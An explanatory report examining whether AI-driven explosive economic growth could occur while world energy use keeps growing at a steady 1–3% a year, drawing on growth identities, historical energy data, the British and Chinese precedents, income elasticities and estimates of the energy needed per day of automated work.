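# Explosive AI-driven economic growth and the growth of energy consumption

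## What explosive growth and constant energy growth mean

Explosive growth means that gross world product grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Some economists and AI forecasters think advanced artificial intelligence could cause explosive growth this century. World energy use grew by only 1.3% in 2025, just below its average rate for the previous decade, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

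At these rates, output and energy use diverge quickly. A quantity that grows at a rate g per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so output growing by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, while energy use growing by 1.3% a year doubles in about 54. After ten years, output would be almost fourteen times as large, and energy use would have risen by 14%. Whether this combination is arithmetically possible, whether physics allows it, and how likely it is are separate questions, since it might pass the first test or even the first two and still be very unlikely.

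### Explosive growth, and why some expect it

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, required gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from spring 2023, used a stricter definition of at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Duration matters a good deal for energy, because spare capacity might conceivably cover a single year of 30% growth, but ten such years would require a large change either in the energy system or in what the economy gets out of each unit of energy.

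The case for explosive growth starts with the limit that the supply of workers places on output. Investors can add machines as fast as they can save, but they can't manufacture people to run them, so each additional machine contributes less than the last. Full automation would remove that limit, because AI and robots could do all the work that people do in production, and firms could build more of them. Davidson describes a loop that operated over most of history, in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since about 1900. AI systems that could replace people would restart the loop.

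Erdil and Besiroglu add that a growing machine workforce might be enough for explosive growth even without new ideas. They estimate that matching one human brain's computation would cost about 15,000 dollars at the hardware prices of the time. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that saved about a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. The calculation includes only labour and capital as inputs, so it leaves out any limit from energy supply. Elsewhere, they discuss energy as one of the inputs that may be hard to expand quickly.

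Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period when AI progress, and then economic growth, speeds up sharply. A takeoff model forecasts when that period begins and how fast events move after that.

Many economists expect no explosive growth, or expect it much later, mainly because production consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Economists call the tasks that machines cannot yet do, such as deciding what to compute, "weak links", because they limit what the other tasks can produce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, put weak links into a growth model and calibrated it on American data. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5% a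 year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth does explode, but incomes do not become infinite until around 2060.

Expert forecasts are mostly cautious but vary widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, among others, about American growth. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with a range from 1.0% to 7.0%. The median among AI specialists was 5.3%. Respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. That scenario stops short of full automation, which would change the odds. In their debate, which assumed that AI can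 perform most or all human tasks, Clancy gave explosive growth a 10 to 20% chance and Besiroglu gave it 65%. Neither estimate has a track record, because both rely on economic models working far outside the conditions they were built to explain.

Gross world product measures the value of output, which can grow faster or slower than the quantity of steel, machinery and buildings. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. He does not convert this into gross domestic product because, he argues, prices would collapse once machines made everything, including more machines. The distinction matters for energy use because making twice as much machinery by the same methods takes about twice the energy, while doubling the value of output may take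 much less if the added value comes from better software or medicine.

### Three readings of "constant growth in energy"

"Constant growth" is ambiguous, and the answer depends on which meaning is used. It ordinarily means that energy use rises by the same percentage each year. The amount added each year then grows, and even 1.3% a year multiplies energy use by 3.6 over a century.

A person looking at a chart in physical units might instead mean that the world's energy use rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage falls as the total rises. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports figures from the Energy Institute, a professional body whose statistical review is the other standard source of world figures. The institute counted an increase of 10 exajoules in 2025, or 1.7%, to a total of just over 600. (An exajoule is a billion billion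 joules.) Energy use would double in about 41 years if it rose by 1.7% every year, and in about 60 years if it rose by 10 exajoules every year.

The phrase can also mean, much more strongly, that energy use would keep growing at its present rate even if the economy changed completely. The present rate was observed in an economy where output grows by about 3% a year and people do most of the work. Extending it through a period of full automation assumes that energy use would hardly respond to a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. That may be true, but past data cannot establish it, because none of the data come from a fully automated economy.

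Constant energy growth here means that energy use rises by about the same percentage each year, somewhere between 1 and 3%. This definition leaves open whether that rate would continue during explosive economic growth, which is the question this report examines.

### Primary energy, final energy and electricity

The growth rate of energy also depends on where along the supply chain statisticians measure it. Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy, such as coal, oil, gas, nuclear fuel or sunlight turned to power. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol in a tank or gas in a boiler. Electricity makes up about 22% of final energy worldwide, according to Evans and Nam. Roughly two-thirds of primary energy turns into waste heat before it does anything useful. Transport wastes a larger share, and only about 20 of every 105 units of energy that go into the sector move people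 or goods.

The measures grow at different speeds because they cover different things. World electricity demand rose by about 3% in 2025, some 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. So even if AI is driving up demand for electricity, total energy demand may not be growing nearly as fast. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, suggest that AI could raise electricity growth from 3% to 15% a year. If it did, and all other final energy use stayed flat, total final energy use would rise by only 3.3% in the first year, because electricity is a modest share of it. Ten years later, electricity would make up more than half of the total, and the total would be growing by about 8% a year.

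Accounting rules also distort the figures. The usual measure of primary energy, "total energy supply", includes all the energy in fossil and nuclear fuels but only the electricity produced by wind and solar power. If solar panels replace a coal plant that burns three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, users receive the same amount of electricity, but measured primary energy falls by two units for each unit they receive. Until 2024, the Energy Institute corrected for this by crediting wind and solar with the fuel that a fossil plant would have burned. It dropped the correction in 2025, partly to show the higher efficiency of an electrified system.

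The energy that does useful work can thus grow faster than primary energy, which lets output grow somewhat faster than the primary energy figures suggest. But if two-thirds of primary energy is wasted, even eliminating all waste, which no real system could do, would only triple the useful energy from the same supply, and could do so only once. Output growing at 30% a year triples in a little over four years.

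### The identity that connects output and energy

Energy productivity is economic output per unit of energy used. (Statisticians more often publish its inverse, energy intensity.) Output therefore equals energy use multiplied by energy productivity, and from one year to the next:

(1 + growth of output) = (1 + growth of energy use) × (1 + growth of energy productivity)

When the rates are small, the product of the two growth terms is negligible, and the relation becomes a simple sum:

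growth of output ≈ growth of energy use + growth of energy productivity

In 2025, for example, world output grew by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%, so energy productivity rose by about 1.8%; the IEA describes the improvement in energy intensity as nearly 2%. Economists call it decoupling when output grows faster than energy use. Decoupling is relative when energy use still rises, as it did in 2025, and absolute when energy use falls while output grows.

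The exact form is safer at explosive growth rates. If energy use keeps rising by 1.3% a year, output can grow by 30% a year only if energy productivity rises by about 28% a year (1.30 / 1.013 = 1.283). Output would also grow by about 30% if energy use and energy productivity each grew by 14%.

The identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing about causes. But it does limit what can happen if AI strongly pushes the economy towards explosive growth.

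Energy use might speed up too. In Binder's simulation of an economy after human-level AI arrives, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Explosive growth of this kind would end constant energy growth.

Another is that energy productivity grows much faster, so that output grows explosively while energy use keeps growing at about its present rate. This would be relative decoupling of the kind seen in 2025, but about fifteen times as fast.

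The remaining possibility is that neither speeds up enough for output to grow explosively. Some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had this in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey under the same title, lists limits on energy and chip supply among their reasons for doubting very fast growth. Energy use might then keep rising by 1 or 2% a year.

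Mixtures are probably more realistic than any pure case. But explosive growth and constant energy growth can occur together only if nearly all of the growth in output comes from rising energy productivity.

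## What has driven energy demand until now

World output is the number of people multiplied by output per person. Putting this into the identity that connects output and energy gives three drivers of energy use:

energy use = population × output per person × energy per unit of output

When growth rates are small, the growth rates of the three drivers again add up to roughly that of energy use. The last driver, energy intensity, has been falling for decades.

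### Population, income and energy intensity

| Growth per year | 1971–2025 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Output per person | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Energy per unit of output | −1.4% | −1.7% |
| Energy use (the sum) | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These rounded rates are based on United Nations population estimates, energy totals from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and world output at purchasing-power parity, which values goods at common prices across countries. Market exchange rates would give less weight to poorer, fast-growing countries, so world output would appear to grow about 0.4 percentage points more slowly in both periods. Energy intensity would also appear to fall 0.4 points more slowly, so total growth in energy demand would stay the same.

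Rising incomes and falling energy intensity have largely cancelled each other out. Since 1971, they have together contributed only about half a percentage point of the roughly 2% annual growth in energy use, and population growth accounts for the rest. This doesn't mean that population growth caused three-quarters of the increase. Population grew fastest in countries where each person uses little energy, while a large part of the extra demand came from China, where population grew slowly and incomes rose very fast.

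Energy use grew 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly in the last decade than over the whole period since 1971. Slower population growth lowered the rate by 0.5 points and a faster fall in energy intensity lowered it by another 0.3, while faster growth in output per person raised it by 0.2.

Population growth would hardly matter during explosive economic growth. If population grew by 1% a year and output by 30%, output per person would rise by almost 29% a year, about fourteen times as fast as in the last decade. AI systems and robots do not count as population, so the energy they use would appear in the intensity term. Past changes in that term had several causes at once, including better machines, a shift from manufacturing to services, and people giving up some uses of energy.

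### The latest totals

World energy demand was about 655 exajoules in 2025 according to the IEA, or a continuous 2.5 kilowatts per person. The Energy Institute's total of just over 600 exajoules is lower mainly because it leaves out firewood and other traditional biomass. Demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, slightly below the average of about 1.4% over the previous ten years. The IEA attributes the slower growth to a weaker world economy, less growth in energy-intensive industries, lower demand for cooling and faster gains in efficiency. China's energy use rose by 1.7%.

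Electricity demand rose 3% in 2025, slightly above the ten-year average of 2.8%. Since 2019, electricity demand has grown by 3.3% a year and total energy demand by 1.5%, according to UA.News' *Cooling demand surpasses heating demand for first time*, which reports figures from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, which would raise consumption from 28,600 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. The causes are mostly familiar, such as factories, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps, with data centres adding to them. Weather can also change a single year's figure substantially. India's demand grew only 1.6% in 2025, when an early monsoon reduced the need for cooling,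 and the IEA expects 7% growth there in 2026.

Total energy use, by contrast, has probably stopped growing for the moment. From late February 2026, war between the United States and Iran partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. The IEA expects world energy demand to be flat in 2026 even though economic output grows by around 3%, according to Portfolio's *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (2026), a Hungarian account of the agency's annual efficiency report. Falling demand for oil and gas offsets growth in renewables and coal. Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026*, an Italian account of the same report, puts the fall in oil demand at 2.6%, the first since 2020.

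Energy intensity will fall by nearly 3% in 2026, after about 2% in 2025 and an average of 1.5% a year so far this decade, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that output can grow without more energy. Rinnovabili notes that part of the improvement comes from households and firms that used less because fuel was scarce or expensive. The improvement is fastest in Asia, which depends most on fuel from the Gulf, with 3.6% in China and 4.1% in India, according to Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026). The global rate also rose to about 2.5% after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then fell back. Even in a severe fuel crisis, the world has yet to reach the 4% a year that governments agreed in 2023 to aim for by 2030.

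### What official projections assume

The IEA publishes long-run scenarios rather than a single forecast. Its current policies scenario includes only measures already in law or in force, and its stated policies scenario adds firmly developed plans. A third scenario works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050. The Hormuz crisis did little to change the main scenarios in the 2026 edition, according to *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026).

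Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that, under stated policies, electricity use grows more than three times as fast as total energy use between 2025 and 2035. Electricity generation rises by 36%, from 32,402 to 43,964 terawatt-hours, or 3.1% a year, which suggests that total energy use grows by about 1% a year or less. (Generation exceeds consumption because power stations use some electricity themselves and grids lose some.) Electricity use more than triples in transport and rises by about 35% in buildings and about a quarter in industry.

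In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), world energy demand rises by about 50 exajoules, or 8%, by 2035 under stated policies, and by 90 exajoules, or 15%, under current policies, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. These increases average 0.7% and 1.3% a year over eleven years. Final energy use also grows by about 1.3% a year under current policies, a rate that the IEA's *Expanding the world we know* describes as similar to that of the last decade. According to the *Outlook*, demand continues to rise until 2050 in both scenarios, led by India and Southeast Asia.

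In the 2026 edition, Europe is the only region whose energy needs fall by 2050, as Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* reports. Demand in North America and Russia stays flat, and growth in China slows sharply or turns into decline. In the net-zero scenario, the whole world uses substantially less energy by mid-century, according to the *Outlooks Comparison Report 2026* from the International Energy Forum, an intergovernmental body.

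None of these scenarios covers explosive economic growth. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* gives efficiency gains of 2.2% a year under stated policies. Together with the 0.7% growth in energy demand, this implies that world output grows by about 3% a year, close to its recent rate. The scenarios project energy use under different energy policies in an economy growing at an ordinary rate, so they can support a forecast of constant energy growth only if one already expects ordinary economic growth.

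### Whether the growth rate has been constant

The best-known argument that energy growth is steady uses American data. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* repeats a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that energy use in the United States has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. At that rate, energy use increases seventeenfold every century. The post says tenfold, which would require only 2.3% a year.

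A bigger problem is that most of this growth reflects the settlement of a continent. The English colonies had about 50,000 inhabitants in 1650, not counting Native Americans, and the United States now has about 340 million. The population therefore grew by 2.4% a year, which leaves about half a percent a year for growth in energy use per person.

American energy use grew by about 3.5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 1% a year from 1973 to 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. It has stayed roughly flat since then, although the economy has grown by more than half. A straight line through nearly four centuries of data hides this plateau. In 2025, however, demand rose at its second-highest rate since 2000, excluding recoveries from recessions, according to the IEA.

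The world as a whole is a less unusual case. The table uses the energy historian Vaclav Smil's estimates, which include firewood and crop residues, for the years before 1971, and the IEA's totals from 1971 onwards. The nineteenth-century figures are rough because nobody measured most of the wood people burned.

| Period | World energy use, start to end (exajoules) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
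| 1800–1850 | 20 to 28 | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 28 to 44 | 0.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 44 to 103 | 1.7% |
| 1950–1971 | 103 to 230 | 3.9% |
| 1971–2025 | 230 to 655 | 2.0% |

Energy use has grown by an average of about 1.6% a year over the whole 225 years, which is close to the present rate. But it grew less than half that fast in the early nineteenth century and more than twice as fast during the post-war boom. Growth in world output sped up and slowed down at about the same times. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by about 1% a year from 1820 to 1870, about 2% from then until 1950, and almost 5% from 1950 to 1973. It has grown by a little over 3% a year since. Energy use grew more slowly than output in most of these periods, but its growth sped up whenever output growth did.

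The slowdown after the early 1970s had several causes. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade, which gave carmakers, power companies and factories good reason to use less. The economies of rich countries also grew more slowly and moved towards services. Growth in world energy use later sped up, from about 1.4% a year in the 1990s to about 2.5% a year in the 2000s.

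### Two precedents for faster growth

Periods when economic growth sped up are better evidence about explosive growth than periods of steady growth, and the original example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output grew by about 0.7% a year in the mid-eighteenth century and about 2.5% a year in the decades after 1830. Growth in coal production also rose, from 1% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to almost 3% in the first half of the nineteenth. Britain mined roughly 3 million tonnes in 1700, 5 million in 1750, 15 million in 1800 and 60 million in 1850.

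The growth in coal use overstates the growth in total energy use, because coal also replaced firewood, draught animals and water wheels. Even counting these sources, energy use seems to have grown at least as fast as output for much of the nineteenth century. Steam engines did work that people and animals had done, and they were very inefficient. Full automation by AI would also replace human labour with machines that need outside energy, but those machines would start out far more efficient than steam engines did.

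China offers a more recent precedent with better data, although the relationship between its economic growth and energy use varied by decade. According to official statistics, output grew by nearly 10% a year from 1980 to 2000 while energy use grew by only about 4.5%, so output per unit of energy rose by about 5% a year. This may be the strongest evidence that a large economy can grow very fast while its energy use grows much more slowly. However, China started with wasteful factories built under central planning, and modernising or closing them saved a lot of energy. Many economists also suspect that the official figures overstated output growth and missed some of the coal that small mines produced in the late 1990s.

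Chinese energy use then began to grow almost as fast as output. Between 2000 and 2010, output grew by about 10% a year and energy use by almost 9%. In 2003 and 2004, as the country rapidly built factories, housing and roads, energy use rose by around 16% a year, faster than output. China accounted for about half of the increase in world energy use over the decade, which is the main reason growth in world energy use rose from 1.4% to 2.5% a year.

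By 2025, China's energy use was growing by only 1.7% a year, while output was growing by about 5%. Incomes were still rising, but construction had slumped and less of the growth came from heavy industry. The amount of energy China needed for growth had thus changed a great deal in 25 years.

Both precedents are far milder than explosive growth. British growth rose by about two percentage points over several generations, and China grew at 10% while it could buy oil, ore and machinery from the rest of the world. But in both countries, an economic acceleration that involved building a lot of physical capital brought a similar acceleration in energy use. This suggests that energy use would not keep growing at its old rate just because it has done so for a long time.

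### Why heavy industry dominates fast-growing economies

Industry uses somewhat less than 40% of the world's final energy, more than either transport or buildings. Most of that energy goes into making a few bulk materials, namely steel, cement, chemicals and aluminium. Industry uses more than half of final energy in China, counting fuels used as raw materials, and roughly a quarter in the United States.

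Fast growth raises the demand for these materials because an economy needs them mostly to add to its buildings and machines, and much less to run them. Suppose that a country's stock of physical capital wears out at 5% a year. If the stock is to grow at a rate g, the country must build new capital each year equal to (g + 5%) of the existing stock:

- at 3% growth, new construction equals 8% of the stock;
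- at 10% growth, it equals 15%;
- at 30% growth, it equals 35%.

If annual growth rises from 3% to 30%, construction relative to the existing stock more than quadruples in the first year. If construction methods stay the same, the energy used to make materials rises by the same factor. After that, construction grows by 30% a year, along with the stock.

China followed this pattern. Investment rose from about a third of its output in 2000 to almost half in 2010, and steel production went from about 130 to 640 million tonnes a year. Making a tonne of steel takes roughly 20 gigajoules, so the extra steel required about 10 exajoules a year by 2010, or around a sixth of the total increase in China's energy use. Cement, glass, copper and the power stations themselves added to this.

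Recent world data show the same pattern, even without an economic boom. Industry has contributed more than any other sector to the growth of energy use since 2019, as Portfolio reports, and its energy intensity has fallen by less than 0.5% a year on average. The IEA expects industrial intensity to fall faster in 2026, but mainly because energy-intensive branches such as petrochemicals are shrinking as a share of industrial output, not because factories are becoming much more efficient.

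Energy demand would therefore depend as much on the kind of growth AI brings as on its speed. Binder's industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, consists almost entirely of new physical capital. Evidence from China suggests it would be the most energy-intensive form of explosive growth. Growth in software or medicine would need far less steel and cement, but the computers doing the work would still need power.

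### How energy use responds to income

Economists describe the link between income and energy using the income elasticity of energy use, which is the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of one, energy use grows as fast as income, and at zero it does not respond to income.

Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth: The Stylized Facts*, compared 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. They found that a country with 1% more income per person typically uses about 0.7% more energy per person, a relationship that changed little over those forty years. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, therefore tends to fall as countries grow richer, although energy use per person continues to rise. This pattern is called relative decoupling.

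The figure describes a pattern across countries and is not a physical constant. It reflects everything that tends to come with higher income, including larger homes, more cars, newer machines and a bigger service sector. It also averages over kinds of energy use that respond to income very differently. *Understanding the Energy-GDP Elasticity* (Burke and Csereklyei, 2016) splits energy use by sector in 132 countries and finds that household use responds very little to income when the data include firewood and similar fuels. Poor families burn a great deal of wood in inefficient stoves and give it up as they become richer. Energy use in transport, industry and services responds much more.

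World energy use has grown about one percentage point a year more slowly than an elasticity of 0.7 alone would imply. Over the last decade, world population grew by 1.0% a year and output per person by 2.1%, which implies growth in energy use of 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.1, or about 2.5% a year. The actual rate was 1.4%. For the period since 1971, the same calculation gives 2.8%, against an actual 2.0%. Part of the gap probably comes from countries such as China and those of the former Soviet Union, which once used unusually large amounts of energy for their income and have moved towards the normal pattern. Technical progress that saves energy at any level of income may explain much of the rest.

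If explosive growth raised output by 30% a year while population grew by 1%, an elasticity of 0.7 would imply that energy use grows by about 20% a year, much faster than today, and doubles in less than four years. Subtracting a percentage point for the gap in past data would hardly change this. In China between 1980 and 2000, energy use grew a little under half as fast as output. Even that much weaker response would imply growth in energy use of around 13% a year.

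For energy use to keep growing by 1.3 to 3% a year, the elasticity would have to fall to between 0.01 and 0.08. The United States has had an elasticity of about zero since 2000, and several European countries have cut their energy use while their economies grew. But these rich countries grew by about 2% a year or less, and they imported many energy-intensive goods, which the world as a whole cannot do.

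## How much more output each unit of energy would have to yield

If output grows by 30% a year while energy use grows by 1.3%, output per unit of energy has to rise by about 28% a year. At that rate it would double every 2.8 years, growing 12-fold in ten years and 147-fold in twenty. After twenty years the world would produce 190 times as much as it does now with about 30% more energy.

### The required rate when energy use grows faster

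The faster energy use grows, the less energy productivity has to rise. The table keeps output growth at 30% a year throughout.

| Energy growth per year | Required growth in energy productivity | Energy productivity after 10 years | Energy productivity after 20 years | Energy use after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 28% | 12× | 147× | 1.3× |
| 3% | 26% | 10× | 105× | 1.8× |
| 10% | 18% | 5.3× | 28× | 6.7× |
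| 13% | 15% | 4.1× | 16× | 12× |
| 20% | 8% | 2.2× | 5× | 38× |

Raising the growth of energy use from 1.3% to 3% a year, the top of the range for constant energy growth, would barely reduce how fast energy productivity has to rise. Even if energy use grew by 10% a year, which it has never done worldwide for any length of time, energy productivity would still have to rise by 18% a year.

If energy use keeps its past relationship to output, its growth would be near the bottom of the table. An income elasticity of 0.7 implies the 20% in the last row, and world totals imply somewhat less. According to Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of a yearly review of progress towards the United Nations' energy goals, world output grew by 3.2% a year from 1990 to 2010 and energy use by 1.9%. From 2010 to 2023 the rates were 3.1% and 1.4%. Energy use thus grew 0.59 times as fast as output in the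 first period and 0.45 times as fast in the second. At those ratios, output growth of 30% a year would bring energy growth of about 17% or 13% a year.

These predictions already assume that growth in energy productivity accelerates sharply, to between 8% and 15% a year. This is conceivable because a fast-growing economy replaces its old equipment sooner. If 5% of the capital stock wears out each year and the stock grows by 30% a year, today's equipment will make up less than a tenth of the total within eight years. At 3% growth, that takes about 28 years. Average efficiency would therefore quickly catch up with that of the best equipment on sale, but after that it could improve only as fast as the best equipment did.

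### What countries have achieved

The world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than it did in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). Each unit of energy therefore yields about 43% more output, a gain of 1.4% a year. If output per unit of energy grew 28% a year, the same total gain would take 17 months.

Individual countries have done better. Tracking SDG7 reports that, among the 20 largest energy users, the United Kingdom cut its energy intensity fastest between 2010 and 2023, by 4% a year. Its economy grew slowly, and most of the improvement came from energy use falling by 2.5% a year. Energy use fell partly because heavy industry closed and the country imported the goods instead.

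China is a better test, because it combined fast growth with a long rise in energy productivity. Its economy grew 25-fold from 1980 to 2015 while its energy use grew sixfold, according to *Energy Efficiency Policies in China and India*. Output per unit of energy therefore rose about fourfold, or roughly 4% a year. Even at the rate of about 5% a year that China achieved between 1980 and 2000, raising energy productivity 147-fold would take a century.

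China's gains were also uneven. Jing Cao and Mun Ho, in a study for EEPSEA, an environmental economics programme for Southeast Asia, attribute the fall in energy intensity before 2000 to better technology. They find that this progress peaked between 2000 and 2002, and that intensity then flattened and even rose slightly until 2005. The improvement then resumed. From 2010 to 2015, output grew by 7.8% a year and energy intensity fell by 18.2% in total, according to Ifri's *The Power of China’s Energy Efficiency Policies* (2018). That means energy productivity again rose by about 4% a year. China made much of this progress by adopting equipment that already existed elsewhere, an option that a world economy growing at 30% a year would not have.

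Energy productivity can also fall when a new technology spreads. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2026) cites estimates for England and Wales in which output per kilowatt-hour fell from $0.21 to $0.11 early in the Industrial Revolution and then recovered only to about $0.13. Firms adopt machines to make money, and saving energy is only one way to do so; steam engines were profitable long before they were efficient. Contucci and his co-authors think AI could repeat this pattern, because companies are deploying it before anyone has a settled theory of how it works. Their explanation rests on one case, since they find no similar collapse when electricity or microelectronics spread.

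The same paper finds that energy productivity in advanced economies has risen almost linearly for forty years. When the same amount is added each year, the percentage gain slowly shrinks, but explosive growth with constant energy growth would need a high percentage gain every year.

### How much each kind of saving could contribute

One-off gains in energy productivity could still be enough for the first few years of explosive growth. At the required rate, a doubling would cover 2.8 years and a tenfold gain about nine.

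Having fewer people work in offices would save little energy. Buildings use around 30% of the world's final energy, according to WAM's *Making buildings more efficient offers a major opportunity* (2026), an account of an IEA report. Homes account for most of this. Offices, shops, schools and hospitals together use very roughly 8% of final energy, and commuting perhaps another 3%. If AI emptied all those workplaces and ended all commuting, output per unit of energy would rise by about 12%, less than six months of the required increase. Former workers would still heat their homes and would probably travel more in their free time.

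Better equipment could save more energy. Many appliances on sale are only half as efficient as the best models, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025), and a building that meets its local standard may use three times as much energy as one in another country with a similar climate. Infobae reports an IEA estimate that heat pumps and better insulation could cut heating bills by 90%. If every vehicle, boiler, motor and factory in the world used half as much energy to do the same job, which is a generous assumption, the savings would cover 2.8 years of explosive growth. Past progress has been far slower, partly because buildings and factories last for decades. Even the 25% cut in buildings' energy intensity that the IEA considers feasible by 2035 would require improving more than twice as fast as now.

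Industry would be the hardest sector to improve. It produces only 20% more value per unit of energy than in 2000. Its energy intensity fell by nearly 2% a year in the 2010s, according to Tracking SDG7, but has hardly improved since. AI might design better furnaces and catalysts, or find ways to use less material in each product. But making steel or cement takes a minimum amount of energy by any process, so this gain has a limit too.

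Electrification helps because electric motors and heat pumps waste much less energy than engines and boilers. Electricity provides about 23% of final energy, and the IEA thinks about 33% would already make economic sense, as Rinnovabili reports. If electric equipment needs a third as much energy as what it replaces, reaching 33% would cut final energy use by about 12%. That covers another six months of growth, though some of this overlaps with the savings from better equipment. Power stations could also improve, but their average efficiency was already 47% in 2023, up from about 40% in 1990, so a perfect system would get only about twice as much electricity from the same primary energy.

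Computer chips are the exception, because they have improved at about the required rate for decades. Koomey and Masanet report in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.6 years before 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since, which is still 31% a year. However, computing equipment of all kinds used only about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, or a little over 1% of its final energy. If chips needed no energy, output per unit of energy across today's economy would rise by less than a month's worth of the required growth.

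Chip efficiency would matter far more in an economy where computers did most of the work and used most of the energy. Koomey and Masanet think current technology is far from the physical limits of computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon processors could become about 200 times as efficient as the best ones then available. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, they would reach that level in about twenty years. Further gains would then require a different kind of computer.

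A shift towards software and services has no such obvious ceiling. Suppose that half of today's output consists of physical goods that account for all energy use, and that their production grows by 1.3% a year. For total output to grow by 30% a year, the other half would have to become 96% of the economy within ten years, valued at today's prices. This is arithmetically possible, but the new services would have to use very little energy, and people would have to keep valuing more of them even after already having several times as much. The resulting economy would also be very different from Binder's industrial explosion.

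### The energy needs of people, AI systems and robots

How little energy those services would need depends on how much it takes to automate a day's work. Contucci and colleagues use a figure of about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy per person per day, an average of 120 watts. Energy statistics leave out food, so poor countries, where people do much of the work by hand, appear to have the highest energy productivity. The difference shrinks when Contucci and colleagues include food. Replacing manual work with machines could therefore lower a poor country's measured energy productivity even if the machines used no more energy than the workers had eaten.

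A humanoid robot might draw about 1 kilowatt while working, or 8 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour shift. It could work more than four times as many hours a year as a person, but its energy use per hour would stay the same. It would also need an AI system to control it, which might run in a distant data centre.

There are two ways to estimate how much power the AI system needs, and both are very uncertain. The first starts from how much computation the brain does. In a 2020 review of the evidence, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain, though he considered anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible. A server with eight current AI chips performs roughly 30 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. On his estimate, it could do the thinking of 30 people at once. Since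 a person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, the same server running all the time could replace around 130 workers.

The other estimate starts from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Suppose an AI system uses 10 million tokens to do an eight-hour day's work, which is within the range that current agents use for analysts' tasks. At 1 dollar per million tokens, the work costs 10 dollars. If 60% of the price covers the cost of running the model, and 12% of that cost is electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the work uses 12 kilowatt-hours.

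| Who does the work | Assumption | Energy per eight-hour day's work |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Food for the whole day | 2.9 kWh |
| A robot's body | 1 kW while working | 8 kWh |
| AI, estimated from the brain | 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second | 0.03 kWh |
| | 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | 3 kWh |
| | 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | 320 kWh |
| AI, estimated from tokens | 1 million tokens | 1.2 kWh |
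| | 10 million tokens | 12 kWh |
| | 100 million tokens | 120 kWh |

In the middle estimates, the energy an AI worker uses is within a factor of about four of the energy in a person's food. But this comparison is too favorable to AI, because a person who loses a job still eats and heats a home. Apart from small savings on offices and commuting, the AI worker's energy use adds to the roughly 2.5 kilowatts that the world uses per person.

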